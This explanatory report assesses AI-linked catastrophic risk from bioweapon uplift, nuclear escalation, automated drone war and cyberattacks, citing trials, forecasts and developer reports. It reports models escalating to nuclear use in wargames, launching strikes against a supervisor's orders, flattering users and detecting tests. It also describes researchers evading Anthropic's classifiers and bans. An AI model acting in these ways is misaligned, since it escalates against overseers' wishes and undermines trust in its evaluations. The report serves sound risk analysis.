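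Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in one month of work, about a third would continue to three months and only 8% to a year. He based this on past bomb plots, a survey of forecasters and, as a rough check, how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. If these estimates are roughly right, AI that helps only the most persistent attackers won't add many successes. To add many, it would have to speed up the work enough for people who normally quit after a few months to finish.

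The other common reply is that laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to learn from text. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. But models have done surprisingly well on tests meant to capture it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a set of practical troubleshooting questions. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, the nonprofit that wrote the test, suggested to Transformer that some "tacit" knowledge may just be scattered information that no person can hold in their head at once. Answering questions about an experiment is still different from doing one, which is why the trials matter.

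### What happened when novices tried

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how scientists build a virus. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

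Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These were mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The safety classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, were off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

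Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance easily explains a difference that small. AI seemed to help more with parts of the work:

- 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the other group, and they got there about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.
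- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (slightly harmful) to 2.62.

Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

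This is fairly weak evidence that AI made no difference to the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attack would be harder in some ways, because the participants didn't have to find materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one project. But they also had only four hours of training in using AI and had to stop after eight weeks, limits that a real attacker might not face.

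The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models again dated from 2025, mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

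The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and only the 47 who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned to a condition. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so comparing the novices with them may overstate how well the novices did. Still, a fourfold difference is large, and the models alone often did even better than the novices using them. A novice with a 2025 model could get much closer to an expert's answers, but there is little sign that novices could also do expert-level laboratory work.

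The laboratory result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected that 7% would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves on biology tests, so those figures could well be too low.

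### What developers have found since

Models have improved a lot since these studies, and most public evidence about the newer ones comes from the companies that sell them. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's own measurements suggested substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". The results of the Active Site trial, which used some of the same models, are consistent with a doubling on a typical laboratory task but not easily with a tripling. Anthropic and the trial may have measured different things, since a better plan on paper doesn't necessarily lead to better laboratory work.

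In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm, Transformer reported. In Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, experts tried to get the models to help with biological threats. In general, the models sped up experts' research but confused novices, because they flattered the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. Anthropic admitted it didn't know how its test results translate into real-world uplift. Models also seem increasingly able to detect tests, which makes their results harder to trust.

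By September 2026 the company was less confident still. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. Tests that used to rule out the danger no longer do, though Anthropic has not shown that the new models are dangerous. It had launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because sophisticated users can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

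The September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. News coverage made them sound simpler than they were. According to ABC News, Anthropic said that it had blocked efforts by "bad actors". But Anthropic explicitly doesn't assert that the scientists involved intended harm, and it blocked only some of their requests:

- In May 2026, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to study how a virus could become more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military research institute was to do the work. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the requests, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped to edit the project's research papers.
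- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weak ones gave mostly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on another family of viruses in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone trying to do the opposite.
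- Two researchers worked on toxins, which don't spread from person to person. The classifier barely interfered, because Anthropic designed it to keep known catastrophic weapons away from novices.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that trained scientists with laboratories and state backing want access to these models and will evade controls to get it, though Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. These scientists are nothing like Amodei's disturbed loner, and trials with novices reveal little about how much AI helps them. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about beginners. Anthropic's risk report includes a separate threat model for the production of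 novel chemical and biological weapons.

### What history shows about failure and scale

Past attempts suggest that making a biological weapon is difficult even with money and organisation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent around $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, Righetti notes. It failed several times to produce biological agents, gave up and made a nerve gas instead. In 1995 its members released the gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. According to Transformer, they could have killed hundreds or even thousands if they had managed to release it as planned.

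States have spent far more on biological weapons. Righetti cites estimates of $35 billion for the Soviet programme and $700 million for the American one. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of people in the 1970s. But no known modern attack by an individual or small group has caused anything like a pandemic, and Amodei acknowledges that neither the Tokyo sarin attack nor the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States involved a contagious agent.

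This record is too small to give a reliable failure rate. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether lack of knowledge or something else is holding people back. The count probably omits attempts that failed early and in secret, and every recorded attempt came before today's AI. The effects of a known plot can also be unclear. In 1763 a British commander, Jeffery Amherst, planned to spread smallpox among Native Americans, but nobody knows how many of the roughly one hundred deaths in Ohio Country that year he caused.

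Accidents may be a better precedent for spread. Righetti lists the 1977 influenza pandemic as a possible accidental release, which would mean that people have already caused a pandemic unintentionally.

An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people even if the pathogen were no worse than those found in nature. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, after Europeans brought it to a population that had never been exposed to it. Righetti uses research on natural pandemics to estimate that an attack would kill 2.5 million people if it started a pandemic, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

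An engineered pandemic requires a pathogen that spreads between people. Natural pandemics come from pathogens that have already done so, but an attacker would have to engineer this ability without being able to test it. Righetti estimates that a released virus has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. Engineers can make many changes at once, while evolution makes a few at a time, but experts doubt that even the best virologists could design a highly lethal, highly contagious pathogen. Designing one that could kill everyone would be much harder still.

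### From capability to yearly risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the largest survey so far of expert views on this scenario. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong track records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or about once in 330 years if the risk stayed constant. If AI could match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, the median expert put it at 1.5%, or about once in 67 years.

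Most of the experts didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, the experts' forecasts therefore imply a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel later that year, the median estimate was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the panel saw the laboratory results.

The two surveys aren't perfectly comparable, because the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and included laboratory accidents in its definition of "human-caused". Even so, forecasters don't seem to believe that passing the troubleshooting test made the world five times as dangerous. They also disagree widely. In the later survey's first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

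Righetti breaks the risk into steps, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. His model covers only individuals and groups of up to five people, and it counts an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

annual expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough education and money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

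| | Without further AI help | If AI greatly helps with laboratory work and planning |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry it out | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | about 1% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of those years nobody would die. The ranges are huge, with Righetti's for the second column running from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model arrived at somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

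The model shows why both sides of the argument about motive can sound reasonable. Righetti assumes that far fewer than one in a million capable people would try in any year, which fits the critics' view that hardly anyone wants to do this. But with nearly a million capable people, even that rate produces a risk worth worrying about. He also assumes that help from AI would double the rate at which science graduates try, because more of them would think it possible. There is very little evidence on how often people would try, and a rate ten times lower would make the final risk ten times lower.

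The second column describes a possible future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a known virus and can also help produce a satisfactory attack plan. In the Active Site trial, of which Righetti was a senior author, the group with AI did 1.4 percentage points worse on a simpler version of the laboratory work, so the models of mid-2025 were apparently far below his threshold. Nobody has published a comparable result for the models of late 2026.

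### Screening and safeguards

Policymakers focus mostly on two barriers, safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders. Safeguards limit how much a model can help an attacker with knowledge and planning. Screening applies later, when the attacker tries to order DNA from one of the companies that make it for researchers. Companies that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This can stop an attacker whichever AI model they used, even if they used none.

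In the United States, screening was still voluntary in early 2026. An order from President Biden would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. President Trump replaced it with a plan to cover other researchers as well, but the deadline for the new rules passed without any being issued, Transformer reported. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require screening. Amodei, who supports a mandate, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies filled a test order that included a dangerous sequence.

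Amodei treats screening as a complement to safeguards on models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological weapons and has added classifiers since mid-2025, because users can trick any model into ignoring its training. The classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Amodei worries that competitors will go without classifiers to save money, since nothing requires companies to keep them.

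Safeguards appeared weak in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. The later cases at Anthropic suggest that classifiers can work well on the topics they cover, but they can't determine a scientist's intentions. They also don't cover other companies' models, and in the first of those cases the researchers' platform used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. For these reasons, Anthropic now argues that companies should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked.

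Forecasters think that the two barriers together could undo most of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. Their median forecast of the annual risk was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if leading models were also proprietary and protected against such tricks, and if the law required companies to screen DNA orders and customers. The 0.4% estimate is a judgement about policies that nobody has tried at scale, and it doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of the model safeguards.

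### How the scenario does on the five tests

Most of the steps could turn out to be false, and researchers have already tested the laboratory step experimentally. Intent is the hardest step to check, because no one can run a trial on it and there are few historical cases. The death toll also follows from the stated cause, at least up to the low millions, because natural pandemics have killed that many people.

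The scenario's weakest point is the claim that AI makes a difference that other tools would not. In tests of novices using 2025 models, AI helped a lot with computer-based tasks but little or not at all in the laboratory. The public evidence on trained scientists, who would need less help, comes mostly from companies' own tests. Taken alone, these results suggest that AI had probably not changed the risk much by mid-2025, but that conclusion is much less certain for today.

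Proponents of this scenario name the barriers, including motive, but say least about the public response. Amodei argues that the attacker has the advantage because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, treatment and vaccination have to be organised across a whole population. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how fast either side would move, and Righetti's model has no separate term for the response. Whether the attacker has the advantage depends on things like early detection, cleaner indoor air and the speed of vaccine production. Manheim told Transformer that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

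Early signs could include a suspicious DNA order, a pattern of requests to a model or an unusual cluster of illness. A state programme would be harder to spot. Anthropic points out that the Soviet programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. The easiest sign to look for is a change in what novices can do. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The panel's median forecast of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7% a year.

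## Nuclear war and automated weapons

Unlike starting a pandemic, which requires obtaining a pathogen that spreads, starting a nuclear war requires no new weapon. Nine countries already have nuclear weapons, and AI would only need to affect somebody's decision to use them. Nobody would have to intend mass death. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could start one by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis.

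AI could lead to nuclear use in five main ways, and several could operate in the same crisis:

- A warning system reports an attack that isn't happening, and leaders believe it.
- Faster tools leave leaders less time to decide.
- A country fears that AI has let its rivals find the forces it would retaliate with.
- A government puts a machine inside the launch decision.
- An AI adviser pushes leaders towards escalation.

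### A false warning

In this scenario, software mistakes something harmless for an attack, the officers on duty pass the warning to their superiors, and leaders order a nuclear strike before the supposed missiles can land. The main barrier to this is a person who doubts the warning.

The standard case is from 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had caused a false alarm, as Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None*. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new system. Ground radar also hadn't detected any missiles.

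Scharre argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. A machine programmed to pass on every satellite alarm would have reported an attack, while one programmed to wait for radar confirmation would have done roughly what Petrov did. But programmers can only write rules for the failures they foresee, whereas Petrov drew on general knowledge of how a war would be likely to begin. Today's language models have a lot of that knowledge and might produce the same argument. But they also invent things, and the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists such hallucinations among the possible causes of accidental nuclear use.

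Petrov's job was to report an attack, and his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a response. The story is often told without those later steps, as if he alone prevented a war. Automating his post would have removed one of several barriers, and nobody knows how well the others would have held. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast points to many Cold War near misses in which automated systems failed and people stepped back. But the record of close calls is a biased sample, because if people had once failed to step back, there might be no one left to record it.

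### Less time, and forces that may no longer be hidden

AI can speed up the preparation for a missile strike, such as picking targets, moving forces and drawing up plans. It doesn't shorten the flight itself, which takes about half an hour from Russia to the United States. If one side does this preparation in minutes, the other may feel that it has to decide in minutes too, on weaker evidence.

Advocates of military AI expect the opposite. The speaker on the same podcast summarises their argument that AI helps a president with an almost impossible decision by picking out threats faster than people can and giving a list of options. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may compress response times. Both claims could be true, since a government could use the minutes AI saves to think or to act sooner.

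The best protection against a hasty launch is a nuclear force that would survive a first strike. A president who knows that the country's submarines could still retaliate after an attack does not need to launch on a doubtful warning.

AI could make nuclear war more likely if it became good enough at combining sensor data to track submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing these forces might put its weapons on higher alert, let junior commanders fire them, or plan to use them early. In a crisis, its rival might mistake these preparations for the start of an attack. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns more generally that AI improves targeting and could destabilise deterrence.

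A successful first strike would be technically very difficult. An attacker would have to find nearly all of the other side's weapons at the same time and destroy them before any could fire, because one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. However, the scenario requires only that a country fear such a strike has become possible. Governments keep their tracking abilities secret, so a worried country can't easily find out that its fear is unfounded.

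### AI inside the launch decision

The Soviet Union came fairly close to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't reach the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to a lower-level official. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. They are more worried that a state could use automation to make threats.

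A threat to start a nuclear war against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automating the threat removes that reason for doubt, because a machine will carry it out regardless. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

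The survey suggests a motive for a government to automate a nuclear launch, which is to frighten its rivals. The system would then fire if a rival crossed the line anyway or a sensor wrongly reported that it had. Leaders' reluctance to give up their most important decision could keep them from doing this, but answers to a hypothetical question can't measure how strong that reluctance is. The Soviet Union was apparently reluctant enough to leave a person in Perimeter.

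Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control over nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. At a round of treaty talks in May 2026, the Trump administration promised to always keep a human "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Russia said at the same talks that human judgement plays a decisive role. China and the United States had jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024, and India made its own statement in February 2026.

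None of this is binding, and the states haven't agreed on what the words mean. In the Pentagon's usage, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorise its targets, and "on the loop" if a person can only intervene to stop it. Perimeter would arguably have met the stricter standard, because an official still had to launch. So would a system that gives an exhausted officer two minutes to approve whatever a screen recommends. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes a more useful minimum, under which decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

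In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against. These states were apparently willing to state the principle themselves but not to let others regulate it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that they start with a formal commitment and hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks".

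### Advice, and what happens in simulated crises

Even when a human makes the final decision, an AI model can give them bad advice. In this scenario, an official asks a model to assess a crisis, the model recommends a nuclear threat or presents one as normal, the leader follows the advice, and the other side responds in kind. The official's own judgement, rival advisers, and the strong norm against nuclear use that has held since 1945 could prevent this.

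Researchers have tried to test the second of these steps by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues reported that all five models they tested escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. Eight AI-run nations spent 14 simulated days choosing from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are long out of date.

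The best-known recent experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the models escalated to threatening a strategic strike, an attack on the other country's homeland.

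The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. When one model made a nuclear move, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games against other models.

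Models reached full nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level, and a rule that simulates accidents by randomly escalating some moves raised its choice to full nuclear war. "Nuclear weapons in 95% of games" is accurate, but it mostly refers to limited strikes.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), reports much less alarming results. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

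Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found nearly the reverse. He had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions didn't mention civilians or morality. Several models recommended launching almost every time, even when their side would have won without it.

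GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much the set-up matters:

| Experiment | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country through a crisis with a fixed end | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | Advise on one final move, with instructions to win | 100% of runs |
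| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five courses of action | Under 2% of answers |

There are two main explanations for why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the texts models are trained on. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of the wargames cause it. In their wargame, two AI-run nuclear powers found ways out of a border crisis, and did so again after one side got new tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

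The table supports League and Dawson, since GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons most when the game offered victory or set a deadline. But the rules can't be the whole explanation. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese, with the same rules and goal. In a follow-up test in English, telling the model to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. What the model learned from texts in each language probably matters too.

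Simulations like these may be a poor guide to the advice a real government would get. Panda and Reddie argue that the games provide data on language models, not on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Some models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented his question as a board game. A defence ministry would also give its system particular instructions and documents, and could ask for more information before choosing, which the models in the benchmark couldn't do. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did give people and six models the same crises, but the people were business students rather than generals.

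The results may also understate some dangers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Inconsistent answers could be a more ordinary problem. Jensen and colleagues asked a model each of their questions on escalation five times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of them. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others, which an official who asked only once would not discover.

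None of these experiments tested whether a leader would follow the advice. The experiments also used models older than the best ones of late 2026.

### From the first explosion to famine

A few nuclear strikes on a battlefield could kill thousands or tens of thousands of people, rather than millions. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulated crises in which AI models usually kept nuclear strikes limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. A scenario with a larger death toll needs a reason for the fighting to spread to cities.

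In a nuclear war, blast, burns and radiation kill people first. Burning cities then produce soot. If the heat carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it can block sunlight for years. Temperatures then drop, harvests fail and people starve, including in countries that took no part in the war.

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the toll for wars of different sizes. Three of their cases give an idea of the range:

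| War | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 larger weapons | 37 million tonnes | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine causes most of the deaths in every case, so the total depends heavily on each step by which fires reduce the food supply. The most disputed step is how much soot rises high enough to cause lasting cooling. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fire from a single explosion in detail and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the planet for long. Robock and others replied that the simulated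 area was suburban and contained too little to burn. The targets also matter, because missile silos in open country would burn far less than cities.

The other big assumptions are about people. Xia and colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops, and they didn't count on farmers switching to hardier crops or on new sources of food. They also assumed that each country shares out its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which is optimistic. The death toll would be lower if people cooperated better than they assumed and higher if there were chaos.

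Even without a famine, the smallest of these wars would directly kill tens of millions of people. This death toll is the strongest part of the nuclear scenario, and it would be the same whether a person or a machine made the mistake that led to the war. The deaths would also come from one cause, although the famine would stretch the event over several years. RAND has studied the separate question of whether such a war could kill everyone.

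### The automated drone war

Critch and Tsimerman imagine a drone war that gets out of control, and they do not mention nuclear weapons. Armies hand their fleets, which number tens of millions of drones, to AI systems, and automatic counterattacks set each other off. The rules for striking back start out narrow, but the counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses a more serious threshold for retaliation on the other side. The drones keep fighting even as the people they were meant to defend die out.

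The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need significant involvement from pilots. But those tools have greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran. The Carnegie Endowment describes the barriers to adoption as those of peacetime or a limited war. A government that was losing a major war might accept much more automation. CNAS's *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024) predicts that competition will end in war at machine speed and beyond human control.

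The survey by Schwartz and Horowitz suggests that automated threats are easier to believe, which could lead leaders to automate counterattacks even though doing so limits their own choices. Respondents were judging nuclear threats, but the same logic could apply to an automated border fleet.

The chain reaction also depends on each response being larger than the attack that provoked it. If both sides answer every attack with one *r* times as large, the *n*th response is *rⁿ* times the size of the first attack. When *r* is 0.8, the tenth response is about a tenth of the size of the first attack, and the clash dies out. When *r* is 1.5, the tenth is almost 58 times as large. Critch and Tsimerman stipulate that the counterattacks are overzealous. Real programmers might mistakenly design them that way, but they could also cap the response or require an order before a second response. Even without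 a cap, the growth would stop when the fleets ran out of drones, ammunition or power.

The scenario also requires that nobody switch the fleets off. Critch and Tsimerman argue that switching them off would be difficult in practice and would make leaders look weak. That could well be true after the first skirmish, but it is much less convincing once whole cities are dying, because continuing the war would then be far more unpopular than stopping it. People could also stop supplying the fleets with parts and power.

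The weakest step is the last one, from a war along some borders to the death of almost everyone. Drones that fight other drones don't kill many people, and Critch and Tsimerman never explain why these drones would attack civilians, including those in countries outside the war. With 50 million drones and about eight billion people, each drone would have to kill roughly 160 people, many of whom would be hiding or shooting back, and a drone that explodes on its target can attack only once. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) considered whether autonomous weapons could cause a far smaller catastrophe, with at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They concluded that even this didn't yet look likely in the near term, given what armies could produce and afford.

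Maas and colleagues saw much more potential for catastrophe in the combination of AI and nuclear weapons, and nuclear escalation may be the most plausible way for this scenario to cause mass death. A drone war between nuclear powers could threaten a government's survival or hit its missile bases, and its leaders might then use weapons that can kill millions within hours. The early steps would be much the same, and outsiders could watch for the most important one, which is a government allowing a border fleet to retaliate without waiting for an order.

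## Cyberattacks on power, water and hospitals

A cyberattack kills people only when they lose something they need, such as heat, clean water or a hospital with access to its records. A cyberattack scenario therefore has to include how losing a service leads to deaths, a step that scenarios about pathogens or nuclear weapons don't need. Chin notes that cyber risks are not typically regarded as catastrophic, though some researchers consider them underrated.

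In general terms, the chain has five steps:

1. A person, or an AI system acting without authorization, breaks into the computers of a utility or a hospital.
2. The intruder gets from the office computers to the systems that run the service.
3. The service stops, and staff can't run it by hand.
4. The outage outlasts people's reserves, such as batteries, generator fuel, stored water and medicine.
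5. People die of cold, heat, infection, fumes or untreated illness.

The public evidence about AI is mostly about breaking in. What researchers know about the deaths comes from blackouts, storms and ordinary criminal attacks.

### What the models can do

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. The level below, High, is for models that make it much easier to scale up existing kinds of attack.

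OpenAI wrote in 2025 that a model at the Critical level could let a single actor cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. It promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, but had not confirmed it. It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and delayed some large training runs until 28 August.

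On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. It planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also has safeguards beyond the model's own refusals, including classifiers and monitoring.

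The tests that OpenAI described in September targeted well-protected general-purpose software. They are strong evidence that Astra can break into computer systems, but they didn't cover the equipment that runs a power station or a waterworks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come closer to testing that, using a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI cautioned that its simulations are easier than real networks because they lack active defenders and common defensive tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported.

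Those results probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

### Deaths in long power cuts

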